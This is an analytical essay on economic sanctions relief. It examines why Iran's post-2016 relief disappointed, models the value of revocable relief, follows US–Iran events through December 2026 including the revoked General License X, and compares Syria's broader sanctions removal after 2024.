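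Levey had been the senior US Treasury official for terrorism and financial intelligence. According to Moarefy, who analysed the deal's legal structure, Treasury officials began visiting foreign banks in 2006 to persuade them to drop Iranian banks. They argued that a bank could never be certain its Iranian partner had no link to illicit activity. By the end of 2008, more than 80 banks had cut back their Iranian business. When the US government wanted banks to return to Iran eight years later, many bankers had accepted this argument, and the government could not withdraw it as easily as it could waive the sanctions.

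Large European banks also limited other banks' ability to make euro payments to Iran. A bank in Asia that wants to pay Iran in euros usually needs a European bank to clear the payment, much as it needs a New York bank for dollars. In mid-2016 the major European banks were clearing euros only for their own direct customers, according to banking contacts of Katherine Bauer, a former US Treasury official who wrote the Washington Institute's analysis. They did not trust other banks to have checked payments connected with Iran. So Iran still depended on large banks even when it avoided the dollar.

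Crisis Group's embassy example comes from an opinion article by its Iran specialist, Ali Vaez, and one of its board members, Thomas Pickering. They wrote that nine months after the sanctions eased, no bank in London would open an account for the embassy's daily business. They do not say which banks refused or why. The example is still revealing because an embassy mostly needs to pay salaries and bills, and Iran and Britain had both signed the agreement.

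### Iran's banks and the Financial Action Task Force

The dispute over who was to blame often concerned the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. Its standards have no legal force, but it assesses countries and publicly names those with weak controls. Levey said banks around the world used these assessments to decide whether and how to operate in a country.

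In February 2016, a month after the sanctions ended, the FATF's member governments agreed on a new warning about Iran. They said they were "particularly and exceptionally concerned" about its failure to deal with terrorist financing and repeated their 2009 call for countermeasures. Russia and China joined the consensus, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran Locks Itself Out of the International Financial System While Blaming Washington*, and neither was likely to have done so to help the United States.

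Some Iranian officials agreed that their banks had fallen behind. The central bank's governor, Valiollah Seif, called the country's banking system "outdated" in January 2016. In a report to parliament, Iran's foreign ministry acknowledged that the country's failure to meet the FATF's requirements was a leading concern for foreign banks. But Seif told an American audience that Iran's economy was "very transparent", and he blamed the FATF for contributing to its isolation.

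Iran passed a law against money laundering and terrorist financing in early 2016 and later adopted a plan to correct its deficiencies. The FATF responded by suspending its countermeasures in June. But banks would want to see the rules working in practice, and an official at Iran's central bank did not expect the IMF to assess them until 2018. Cooperation with the FATF also became a political fight within Iran, where opponents of the nuclear deal and of Rouhani used the issue against him.

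### Four explanations

Amirkhizi, like many Iranian officials, mainly blamed the US sanctions that remained. He said past US penalties had made major banks unwilling to return without explicit permission from OFAC. OFAC said it could not issue a general licence to banks, and by late 2016 it had not given any major bank an individual one. Moarefy, who is more sympathetic to US aims, also thought the remaining sanctions undercut the relief. Foreign companies had avoided Iran partly because of primary sanctions, so removing only the secondary ones left much of the deterrent in place. Iran would get little relief if the companies stayed away, but the sanctions the United States had kept would lose much of their force if the companies returned.

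If remaining US law was the main obstacle, business that needed dollars, Americans or American parts should have struggled, and other business should have recovered. Oil and aircraft fit this pattern well, because refineries could pay for oil in other currencies, while every Boeing or Airbus needed a US licence. The embassy fits less well, because an account in pounds need not involve an American bank, though a British bank would have had to keep any American employees away from the account.

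Overcompliance explains the embassy's case more easily. Kerry thought banks were being too cautious, and Crisis Group described a "chilling effect" that outlived the sanctions. If they were right, large banks with a lot of American business should have refused legal payments more often than small banks, and lucrative trade should still have gone ahead. The evidence fits, since small banks returned, most large ones did not, and oil did better than an embassy's bills. But some refusals may not have been overcompliance, because OFAC confirmed that the relief did not release banks from settlements of earlier sanctions cases.

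In the Washington Institute's article on Iran's isolation, Patrick Clawson blamed Tehran. He described Iranian banks as badly run, heavily politicised and two decades behind international rules. The Revolutionary Guards also had a history of hiding their business ties, so a foreign bank could not easily tell whom it was paying. He thought banks needed assurances from Tehran more than from Washington.

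If this account is right, companies should be cautious in every currency whenever they have to trust an Iranian bank or find out who owns a private firm. The large banks' behaviour and the weak investment both fit, and so does oil, since the seller was a well-known state company. The small banks that returned are harder to explain, because they were dealing with the same Iranian banking system. They may have had lower standards or less to fear from US authorities. Clawson mentions KBC, Belgium's largest bank, which had decided to support established customers' trade with Iran while respecting the sanctions. A careful bank could evidently manage the risk, though KBC had difficulty persuading others to work with it.

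US law also made hidden ownership much more dangerous. Outside Iran, a company that unknowingly does business with a general may be embarrassed, but in Iran it could lose access to the American market if US authorities decided that it should have known who it was dealing with. The two explanations are hard to separate, because better Iranian records and narrower US sanctions would both have reduced this risk.

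Five days after the relief began, Kroenig (2016) wrote in *Will Iran receive the sanctions relief it expects?* that he expected fear of a change in US policy to hold back investment. He pointed out that leading presidential candidates had vowed to tear up the deal on their first day in office, and he gave a major investment a less than even chance of still being safe in a year. Many business leaders had told him they would rather wait.

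Fear of a new president should matter most for investments that take years to pay off and least for quick sales. OFAC's rules widened this difference. If sanctions returned, foreign companies would generally get 180 days to wind down their business and could still collect payment for goods already delivered, but OFAC would not exempt contracts signed before sanctions returned. An oil buyer could easily complete a purchase in 180 days, whereas a company building a petrochemical plant might have spent most of its money and sold nothing. This fear therefore explains the gap between oil sales and investment well, but it doesn't explain why a bank would refuse to handle an embassy's electricity bill.

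| What happened | Remaining US law | Overcompliance | Iran's banks and hidden owners | Fear of a policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil exports recovered | Fits | Fits, if revenue covers the checks | Fits | Fits |
| Small banks returned and most large ones did not | Fits partly | Fits | Fits partly | Fits poorly |
| No London bank would take the embassy | Fits partly | Fits | Fits partly | Fits poorly |
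| Investors held back | Fits partly | Fits partly | Fits | Fits |
| Aircraft approvals took nearly eight months | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |

In June 2016 the FATF suspended its countermeasures, which weakened one of the banks' stated reasons for caution. On 7 October OFAC published clearer guidance that foreign banks could handle dollar transactions with Iran outside the US financial system. If unclear dollar rules had been the main obstacle, large banks should then have started to return. Clawson had predicted that they would not return quickly even with clear permission, and Crisis Group reported on 24 October that major banks were still staying away. But that was only 17 days after the new guidance, and Donald Trump's election in November gave banks a new reason to wait. This evidence therefore cannot show how much the guidance would have achieved under a president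 who supported the deal.

Overcompliance seems to have been the main obstacle to ordinary payments, and fear that US policy would change the main obstacle to long-term investment. The US sanctions still in force made both problems worse, because anyone who misjudged an Iranian partner could still face large penalties. Iran's weak banking controls gave banks a good reason to be cautious, but they do not explain why caution varied so much with a bank's exposure to the United States.

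### Whether Washington broke its promise

On 22 March 2016 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accused the Americans of having "only removed the sanctions on paper". His accusation mixes two US commitments, one to lift a list of named sanctions and another not to undermine the economic benefit Iran should get from their removal.

In 2016 the United States kept its promise to lift the sanctions named in the agreement. It issued the waivers, revoked the executive orders and removed the agreed names from its sanctions lists on the day the agreement required. Amirkhizi reports that Iran had asked for the primary financial sanctions to be lifted too, and that the American negotiators refused. Iran therefore knew when it signed that it would still have no access to dollar clearing.

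According to Amirkhizi, Iranian officials read paragraph 24 of the agreement as requiring the United States to remove any restriction that kept Iran from the full benefit of the relief. But the paragraph covers only other nuclear-related sanctions, and it requires action only if the government concerned agrees that lifting them is appropriate.

Iran's case is stronger than this reading suggests, because the sanctions did not divide neatly into nuclear and non-nuclear. Moarefy found that none of the legal authorities covered by the relief cited Iran's nuclear programme as its only reason. The Treasury ended the U-turn licence in 2008, during a financial campaign that had intensified after nuclear talks collapsed, so an Iranian official could reasonably see the bar on dollar clearing as part of the nuclear pressure. But that bar was not among the sanctions to be lifted. In Annex II the United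 States stated that its list of nuclear-related sanctions was complete, and Iran accepted the agreement containing that list.

In paragraphs 26 to 29, the United States promised to use its best efforts to "prevent interference with the realisation of the full benefit by Iran". It also agreed to avoid any policy "specifically intended to directly and adversely affect the normalisation of trade", and to publish clear guidance. These promises covered what the US government would try to do, and did not set a figure for investment or oblige any bank to open an account.

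The Obama administration did a good deal to meet them. Kerry lobbied European companies, and OFAC published hundreds of pages of guidance and sent staff abroad to explain it. New sanctions also slowed. The Washington Institute counted roughly 20 new designations of people and organisations affiliated with Iran in the year after the deal, compared with more than 100 in the 18 months of the interim agreement before it. Several of the new designations concerned Iran's missile programme. Iran objected to them, but the deal did not prohibit them.

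Licensing was the weakest part of the American record. Crisis Group reports that the average wait for an OFAC licence had risen from 71 to 88 business days, and half the applications remained unprocessed. Vaez and Pickering blamed a shortage of staff and the habits of an office that had spent years discouraging business with sanctioned countries. The United States had promised its best efforts and could have hired more people, though neither cause amounts to a policy intended to hurt trade. The delays affected aircraft, one of the few things the United States had specifically agreed to license.

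This evidence does not support the charge of a broken promise in 2016, although Iran had a fair complaint about slow licensing. Bhandari and Schwartz add that Iranian negotiators knew from the start how the remaining sanctions would complicate the relief. The US withdrawal in 2018 is a separate matter, because it took back the relief that the deal had named.

Iran also had few ways to enforce a promise of best efforts. It could take a complaint to a joint commission of the parties and then to their foreign ministers. If that failed, the agreement let Iran stop meeting some or all of its own commitments, but that would have risked the oil sales it had already regained. It could not claim compensation or impose a smaller penalty.

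Vaez and Pickering suggested that OFAC publish monthly progress reports and set a target for issuing licences faster. If the negotiators had written such a target into the agreement, Iran could have shown exactly when the United States missed it.

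## Relief that can be withdrawn, Iran from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the United States withdrew Iran's sanctions relief while Iran was complying with the nuclear agreement. In 2026 it licensed Iran to sell oil, then revoked the licence 15 days after publishing it, following attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The power to reimpose sanctions protects the country that imposed them against cheating, but it also makes relief less valuable to investors and to a target that complies.

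### What revocable relief is worth

Suppose sanctions relief brings the target a benefit V at the end of each year. After each payment there is a chance h that the sender withdraws the relief for good. The target values money less the later it comes, so it discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r. The first payment is worth V/(1 + r) today. The second is worth V(1 − h)/(1 + r)², because it arrives only if the relief survives the first year's risk. Continued indefinitely, the series adds up to

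V / (r + h)

A yearly risk of withdrawal therefore lowers the value of relief by the same amount as an equal rise in the discount rate. The table uses a V of 10, for example in billions of dollars, and an r of 10 percent.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal (h) | Value of the relief today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 67 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 20% | 33 |
| 40% | 20 |

Relief loses value fastest when h is low. Raising h from zero to 10 percent reduces the value of relief to the target by 50, but raising it from 30 to 40 percent reduces that value by only 5. A sender with a bad record therefore gains little by becoming slightly more reliable. If the target would lose 60 by dismantling a weapons programme, it should agree only when h is below about 7 percent. With h at 40 percent, the sender would have to triple the yearly benefit to make the deal worthwhile.

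A company can make the same calculation with its own profits. Suppose it must spend $40 million to enter the target's market and would then earn $10 million a year. Without any risk of withdrawal, those earnings are worth $100 million, so it enters. At a risk of 15 percent, they are worth $40 million, and it only breaks even. At 40 percent, they are worth $20 million, and it would lose half its investment on average. An oil trader with no entry cost can still profit from a single cargo.

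The target then loses twice, because the relief may be withdrawn and because investors stay away while it lasts. If investment makes up 4 of the target's yearly benefit of 10, and a 40 percent risk of withdrawal keeps every investor away, the target receives only 6 a year. Its relief is worth 12 instead of 20.

These calculations treat all withdrawals alike, but a compliant target cares only about the risk that it will lose relief despite complying. Suppose that each year the sender has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing relief from a compliant target and a 65 percent chance of withdrawing it from a cheating one. Relief is then worth 67 to the target if it complies and 13 if it cheats, so it loses 54 by cheating. If those chances are instead 40 and 100 percent, the values are 20 and 9, and the target loses only 11 by cheating. The sender must be able to withdraw relief to have any such threat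 against cheats, but reimposing sanctions on compliant targets weakens that threat, because cheats then have less to lose.

The formula is too simple for a real forecast. In the United States, the risk is concentrated around changes of president, and a government that withdraws relief may later restore it. The formula also depends on h, which nobody can observe directly.

### The withdrawal of 2018

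President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the JCPOA and reimpose its sanctions. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the agreement's limits. Trump objected mainly that some of those limits would expire and that the agreement did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were objections to the agreement itself, so Iran could not have prevented the withdrawal by complying more carefully.

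The French energy company Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of South Pars, a huge gas field in the Persian Gulf. It said it would stay only if it got a US waiver, and it left in August 2018 without one. The carmaker PSA and the shipping company Maersk also pulled back. The European Union updated its law forbidding companies to obey the US sanctions, but most large companies had far more business in America than in Iran. Their withdrawal was mostly a response to the sanctions themselves rather than overcompliance, because the United States had again made dealings with Iran's oil, car and shipping industries punishable.

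In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border. A European importer of Iranian pistachios, for example, would pay a European exporter of medicine, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio seller. This required trade of similar value in both directions, but Europe bought little from Iran after it stopped buying oil. INSTEX also began with food, medicine and medical goods, which US sanctions already largely exempted.

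INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020, before its owners closed it in 2023. The European governments accused Iran of blocking its use, while Iranian officials had long complained that Europe was offering too little. Whichever account is closer to the truth, a European company paid through INSTEX could still lose its American business.

### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

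Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year after the US withdrawal and then began to exceed them. By 2025 it held uranium enriched to 60 percent, above the 3.67 percent the agreement allowed. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then restricted inspections.

Britain, France and Germany started the UN's 30-day procedure that August, citing Iran's breaches. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran replied that the Europeans had lost the right to complain, because the United States had abandoned the agreement and Europe had not delivered the promised trade. Russia and China also argued that the procedure was legally invalid. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the old sanctions returned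 on 27 September, New York time.

This use of revocable relief was much better justified than the 2018 withdrawal, because Iran had broken the limits. But Iran also had a grievance, since it had exceeded them only after losing most of what it had received for accepting them. The procedure required no independent finding of a breach. It was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to act before then or lose the option.

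### The memorandum of June 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck Israel and US bases in the region and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but five days later the United States started blockading Iranian ports. In May, Iranian media reported that Iran wanted all sanctions lifted in a final settlement, while Washington offered temporary oil waivers during the talks (Demir 2026, *US accepts temporary waiver of Iran oil sanctions during negotiations*).

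Trump, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian and the prime minister of Pakistan, the mediator, signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026) reproduces all 14 points. The two governments declared an end to military operations "on all fronts, including in Lebanon", and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The United States would end its blockade within 30 days. Iran would use its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage for commercial ships, free of charge for 60 days.

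The memorandum required the Treasury to issue sanctions waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately, and to keep issuing them "until the termination of sanctions". It contained no clause allowing the United States to suspend them if Iran misbehaved. US officials nevertheless presented the relief as conditional. One said the agreement gave Washington "a dial" (The Express Tribune, *What's in the MOU*, 2026). Another said that the more Iran cooperated on its nuclear programme and stopped funding terrorism, the more access it would gain to the world economy (Bhardwaj, *US-Iran Peace Talks*, 2026).

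Within a week the two governments disagreed about what they had exchanged. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Iran had committed to "free and open transit" and to letting nuclear inspectors in (DeCamp, 2026, *US Treasury Department Issues Waiver for Iranian Oil Sales Amid Switzerland Talks*). Iran denied promising to admit inspectors, according to St. Vincent Tribune's *What the US and Iran agreed*. Iran also announced the release of $12 billion in frozen funds, which Washington did not confirm. Trump said that any released money would go into an account under US control and be spent only on American food and medical supplies. The memorandum was closer to Iran's position, since it called for the funds to be usable to pay anyone Iran's central bank chose.

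### General License X

OFAC published the oil waiver on 22 June as *General License X*, valid until 21 August. It covered the production, sale and delivery of Iranian crude, fuels and petrochemicals, along with insurance, crewing and other shipping services. It also applied to tankers already under sanctions and to imports into the United States. A licence issued in March had covered only oil already loaded on tankers, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List (2026).

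General License X also let buyers pay Iran in dollars, which the 2016 relief had not allowed. Iran had not sold oil for dollars since 2007, according to ABC News' *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026). In law, the license removed one of the main obstacles to Iran's trade after the JCPOA, but only for two months.

Lawyers immediately warned clients about the time limit. On 29 June, National Law Review's *OFAC's General License X and the Easing of Iran Energy Sanctions* (2026) said that OFAC might revoke the licence early and advised companies to settle in their contracts who would bear the loss if it did. British and EU sanctions also remained, which could make insurance and finance hard to get. A sanctions consultant told Reuters, in an article carried by Dawn, that he expected no multi-billion-dollar commitments until the politics were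 much more stable.

There seems to be no published total for the oil sold or paid for under the licence. Export estimates from two tracking firms give a rough idea of the volumes. Gulf News' *Tightened sanctions and shipping curbs slash Tehran’s crude flows to six-year low* cites Vortexa, while The National's *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low* (2026) and the Atlantic Council (2026) cite Kpler. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* reports a much higher figure from Iranian officials.

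| Period | Barrels a day | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026, before the war | About 1.5 million | Kpler, in Atlantic Council |
| May 2026, under the US blockade | 209,000 | Vortexa, in Gulf News |
| 1 to 23 June | 565,000 | Kpler, in The National |
| All of June, projected | Just over 720,000 | Kpler, in Atlantic Council |
| After the memorandum | 1.66 million | Iranian officials, in bne IntelliNews |

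Iran would have exported about 11 million barrels in the licence's 15 days at the projected June rate, or about 25 million at the rate Iranian officials claimed. Even the tracking data are uncertain. The National also reports Kpler's total of roughly 22 million barrels by 23 June, which implies almost a million barrels a day.

Much of this oil would have moved without the licence. Kpler found that weekly exports had risen from between four and five million barrels to about nine million before OFAC published the licence. The most likely reason is the lifting of the blockade. Nearly all the cargoes were going to China, which had bought most of Iran's oil despite the sanctions. A Kpler analyst had seen no interest from other buyers, though he spoke barely a day after the licence was published.

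The licence might have been worth up to $3 billion to Iran over two months, by some estimates Reuters collected, or $750 million for 15 days if spread evenly. Iran probably gained less, because new buyers need time to arrange ships and insurance, and buyers often pay for oil some weeks after it is loaded.

### The attacks and the revocation

At least three commercial ships were attacked in or near the strait on 6 and 7 July. Among them were the Saudi oil tanker Wedyan and, according to RANE's *U.S. Revokes Sanctions Waivers for Iranian Oil Exports* (2026), the Qatari gas carrier Al Rekayyat, which was badly damaged. The Treasury revoked General License X hours after the British military reported the attacks, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026).

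Its replacement, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), barred new purchases and loading at once and gave companies ten days, until 17 July, to finish existing deals. Any payment to a blocked person, including the Iranian government, now had to go into a blocked account in the United States. A refinery could therefore lawfully receive and pay for its oil, but Iran could not spend the money. Ten days was also short for physical trade, since a tanker takes about three weeks to sail from the Gulf to China. In 2018 companies had at least 90 days to wind down most activities.

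US forces began striking Iran within a day of the revocation, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. A US official called the strikes "punishment, not proportional", according to Iran International's *US strikes on Iran are 'punishment, not proportional,' US official tells CNN* (2026). Iran retaliated against US facilities in six countries, and shipping through the strait stopped, according to Trend's *Iran says locations linked to aggression will become legitimate targets*.

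The US argued that Iran had attacked ships it had promised to let through. *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil after strikes* (Gokmen, 2026) quotes a US official as saying that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" and that Iran would benefit only through "good behavior". Saudi Arabia held Iran fully responsible for the attacks, and Qatar, which was mediating, demanded an urgent explanation.

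Iran's foreign ministry said that it had acted in good faith and that Washington was using pretexts to excuse its own violations, according to Shafaq News' *Washington to revoke license for Iranian oil sales after Hormuz attacks* (2026). Iran had complained since June that the United States was not carrying out the memorandum. On 29 June, Press TV's *Iran says talks with US contingent on implementation of key MoU provisions* (2026), from Iranian state media, reported that talks would begin only once key terms were in force. The next day, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the first of these was an end to the fighting on all fronts, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's Arabic service. The memorandum partly supported him, because it made negotiations on a final deal depend on first steps towards ending the fighting, reopening the strait, lifting the blockade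 and releasing Iran's money.

In the dispute at sea, Iran wanted ships to use a northern route under its control, while the US Navy had opened a southern one along Oman's coast. Iran attacked ships on the southern route, Kimball and Cassella (2026) report in *U.S. revokes Iran oil sales authorization after tanker attacks*. The memorandum did not say which route ships should take and left the strait's future administration to later talks, so Iran could argue that it controlled the arrangements for passage. But firing on merchant ships is very hard to reconcile with using best efforts to keep them safe.

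If Iran carried out the attacks, as the United States and Saudi Arabia said, it committed the clearest breach. But the United States also departed from the memorandum, which called for waivers until sanctions ended. OFAC issued a waiver for only 60 days, then withdrew it under a condition that the memorandum did not contain. The memorandum provided for a body to monitor compliance, and the mediators had announced a group to handle disputes, but the Treasury acted before either could have investigated.

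### Negotiations up to December 2026

The 60-day deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August. By late August Trump had lost interest in the memorandum's original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The two governments held further talks at the United Nations in September, without a breakthrough. By then the United States had reimposed a blockade, while Iran demanded that ships coordinate their passage with its forces.

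Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 17 October that Iran was open to dialogue based on "mutual respect and credible guarantees". Xinhua's *Iran's FM says Tehran ready for dialogue based on mutual respect* (2026) reports that he had sent Washington a plan under which the strait could reopen within seven days if certain conditions were met. By late November Iran had shortened the timeline to two days. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reports that Iran wanted the United States to lift the blockade and sanctions first.

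The Americans also wanted assurances. On 2 November Vice President JD Vance reported progress and said there was no deadline, but insisted on a "verifiable commitment" that Iran would not rebuild its nuclear programme, according to Israel National News. Later that month Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him, according to Mediafax's *Ministrul de Externe al Iranului spune că vrea să pună capăt războiului*.

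Araghchi said the June memorandum was "no longer on the table" in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington*. He asked what use an agreement would be if it were broken two months later and war resumed. He said Iran would negotiate over its uranium enriched to 60 percent but would not send it abroad.

On 30 November Baghaei was asked whether a later US president would respect a deal. He said nothing could guarantee it, because American elections amounted to a change of regime every four years. He argued that only Iran's own strength could make the other side keep its word, according to the Iranian newspaper Javan.

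A government that believes sanctions relief can be withdrawn has reason to offer concessions it can take back. Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz again within days of a broken promise, but it would struggle to recover uranium it had shipped abroad. Its negotiating position is consistent with this reasoning, but Iran would also keep its uranium if it wanted the option of building a bomb, whatever guarantees it received.

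No direct talks were planned in early December. Iran wanted sanctions lifted and the blockade ended before any meeting, and the United States refused to make concessions just to secure one (The Times of Israel, *Vance meets Gulf officials to open communication channels with Tehran*). Pezeshkian said on 4 December that Iran was still ready for dialogue, even though those who claimed to favour it had "attacked us three times" during earlier talks (Hindustan Times, *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message*, 2026).

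### Whether revocability was the fault

The two-month licence in the June deal arguably worked as designed. US officials had insisted that any benefit could be revoked at any time, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*, and they stopped the benefit on the day they judged that Iran had broken its side. One could still blame the deal's failure on how easily Washington could withdraw the relief. Few companies would build a business on a two-month licence, so Iran gained little from it and had little to lose by putting it at risk.

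The reply is convincing about the money, because without the power to revoke the licence, the United States would have had to let Iran keep earning dollars while accusing it of firing on tankers. The licence was much less effective at changing Iran's conduct. The prospect of losing it did not prevent the attacks, and revoking it did not reopen the strait. US strikes followed so quickly that nobody can tell what the revocation alone would have achieved.

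A more durable licence would have given Iran more reason for restraint. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that permanent oil relief could be worth "at least tens of billions of dollars". But durable relief would not have settled who controlled the strait, and Iran may have valued that control more than the oil income. The relief was worth so little partly because it could be revoked, but the dispute over shipping better explains why it collapsed.

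The 2018 US withdrawal is much stronger evidence against revocable relief than the events of June 2026. In 2018 Iran lost its benefits while it was complying, and after it had made concessions that were hard to undo, such as disabling the Arak reactor. In June 2026 each side mainly offered steps it could reverse within days, so neither was left having made a large concession for nothing.

The sender can keep the power to punish a breach and still reduce the risk to a compliant target. It could agree to withdraw relief only after an outside body has found a breach, or to suspend part of it while that body investigates. The sender would have to accept some delay, which is hard when ships are under fire, and a president could still ignore the procedure. Protecting completed sales would be easier. On 7 July, OFAC could have barred new cargoes and still let Iran use the payments for oil it had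 already delivered.

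## Relief that did arrive in Syria, and the wider record of ended sanctions

Syria is the strongest recent evidence against the claim that promised relief fails to arrive. Within 21 months of Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, the United States had ended nearly all its country-wide restrictions on Syria, including a mandatory sanctions law that only Congress could repeal. Business has been slower to follow, though Syria also has problems that lifting sanctions cannot solve.

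### The order in which restrictions ended

Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels that overthrew Assad, became president. His movement, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), once had ties to al-Qaeda. European governments eased sanctions first. According to Just Security, in the first three months after Assad's fall the EU granted relief early and adjusted it as events developed, while the United States preferred to "wait and see". The EU removed its economic sanctions in May 2025. On 13 May, President Trump announced that the United States would lift its own.

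The American steps below come from OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026) and an account by the law firm Katten on Mondaq.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Ended the national emergency over Syria and revoked six executive orders | The president |
| 8 July 2025 | Revoked HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation | The secretary of state |
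| 2 September 2025 | Dropped licence requirements for goods with mainly civilian uses | The Commerce Department |
| 7 November 2025 | Took al-Sharaa and his interior minister off a terrorism blacklist | The administration |
| 18 December 2025 | Repealed the Caesar Act | Congress and the president |
| 24 August 2026 | Took Syria off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and HTS off the blacklist | The State Department |

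The June 2025 order removed the legal basis for OFAC's Syria programme, so OFAC delisted everyone it had blocked solely under that programme and released their property. The president also waived parts of two statutes, the Syria Accountability Act and a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons. Both laws remain on the books, so a later president could end the waivers.

HTS stayed on the blacklist for more than a year after the June order, even though its former leader was running the country, so a bank that paid a Syrian ministry risked dealing with a listed group. General License 25 authorised such payments, and OFAC kept it in force until HTS came off the list. OFAC then revoked the licence because nobody needed it any more. This took no relief away from Syria, whereas the revocation of General License X did take relief away from Iran.

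### How Congress came to repeal the Caesar Act

The Caesar Act of 2019 threatened mandatory sanctions on foreigners who supported the Syrian government or did certain kinds of business with Syrian industry, including energy and infrastructure. Repeal mattered more than any 180-day waiver for long-term investments such as power stations.

Congress put the repeal in the defence bill it passes every year, so members did not need to pass a separate bill on Syria. The repeal took effect without conditions, but for four years the president must regularly tell Congress whether the Syrian government is fighting Islamic State, respecting minorities and refraining from unprovoked attacks on its neighbours, among other things. If the reports are bad, he can consider new sanctions on individuals, but the old sanctions do not return automatically. The 2015 Iran act was harsher, since a failed certification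 opened a fast route to reinstating sanctions.

The repeal probably came quickly because Assad's government, which Congress had meant to punish, no longer existed, so nobody could call a vote for repeal a favour to him. Assad's successor had also renounced his own movement's ties to al-Qaeda, and Syria joined the US-led coalition against Islamic State in 2025. Trump wanted the relief, and members of both parties supported it.

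Besides goodwill in Washington, Syria's supporters had a U.S. president who had publicly promised relief and a bill that was going to pass anyway. Goodwill alone would not have been enough. Kazakhstan also had plenty of it, but in September 2026 it was still waiting for release from the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

### The terrorism list

Syria had been on the list of state sponsors of terrorism since the State Department first issued it in 1979. The listing restricted foreign aid, arms sales, some exports and some financial transactions. Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026 that he intended to remove Syria, and the removal took effect on 24 August, after a 45-day review period. The Syrian government described the listing as the last major impediment to investment, according to *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (Dalatey, 2026).

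Some restrictions remain after the listing ends because agencies have to rewrite their own rules. The 10 percent threshold for American content that brought Airbus's sales to Iran under US control also applied to foreign-made products for Syria. The Commerce Department can now raise it to 25 percent, but only by publishing a new rule, as the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria’s Economic Reintegration* (2026) explains. Until it does, a European company selling Syria telephone exchanges with 15 percent American content would still need a licence, unless one of the September 2025 exemptions covered them.

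The United States also still blocks Assad and his associates, human rights abusers, drug traffickers and groups linked to Iran, so companies have to check whom they are dealing with. US authorities can still pursue companies for violations committed before July 2025.

### What reached Syria by the summer of 2026

Banks were slow to respond. Global financial institutions were unwilling to support transactions or investment in Syria while it was on the terrorism list, according to Bourse & Bazaar Foundation. They were partly obeying the law, because US rules still prohibited certain transactions with listed governments. Banks also feared lawsuits from victims of terrorism, and members of Congress from both parties blamed the "immense perceived risk" of dealing with a listed country in a letter.

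In March 2026, Syria's central bank reactivated its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reconnecting it to the dollar system. But a Syrian importer still needs a commercial bank that will send a payment to its supplier. In July, a Syrian executive told The National that correspondent banks and credit guarantee agencies were still reluctant, partly because of the terrorism listing. Nobody seems to have published a count of Syria's correspondent accounts or a total for its foreign payments, so such testimony is the best evidence available.

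The licensing record is better. Jacob McGee, a senior State Department official, said in July that export licences for Syria took six weeks, compared with nine months in Assad's last years, and that Washington had rejected none since lifting most of the sanctions. This is the administration's own account and does not include the number of applications. Even so, the reported record compares well with Iran's in 2016, when the average wait for an OFAC licence grew after relief began.

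Much more investment has been announced than completed. Mohamed Alabbar, the founder of the Dubai property company Emaar, committed $18 billion to projects. The Dubai port operator DP World promised $800 million to upgrade the port of Tartus, where it was starting operations in August, according to The National. Even if both spent the full amount, they would cover less than 9 percent of the $216 billion that the World Bank considers the minimum cost of reconstruction.

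Few deals with American companies had become public by July. Syrian state media reported in June that ConocoPhillips and a partner would develop gasfields, but didn't give the location or the terms. Ten American companies attended a business forum in Damascus in July. McGee pointed to 18,000 new companies registered in Syria in 2025, but registration costs little and a registered company may never invest.

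Syria had a better start than Iran in some respects, with a broader set of legal changes, faster licences and active help from the State and Treasury departments in finding banks. But it had much less to sell. Iran could return its oil exports to their earlier level within six months because its wells, terminals and customers were already in place, while Syria has to rebuild much of its economy before it can export much.

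### Obstacles that sanctions relief could not remove

The Financial Action Task Force has kept Syria on its "grey list" since 2010 because of weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Syria's finance minister said in 2025 that the country would leave the list "very soon", but it was still there in August 2026. The task force was preparing its first full evaluation of Syria since 2006, and the World Bank had just approved a $100 million grant to modernise the country's financial sector.

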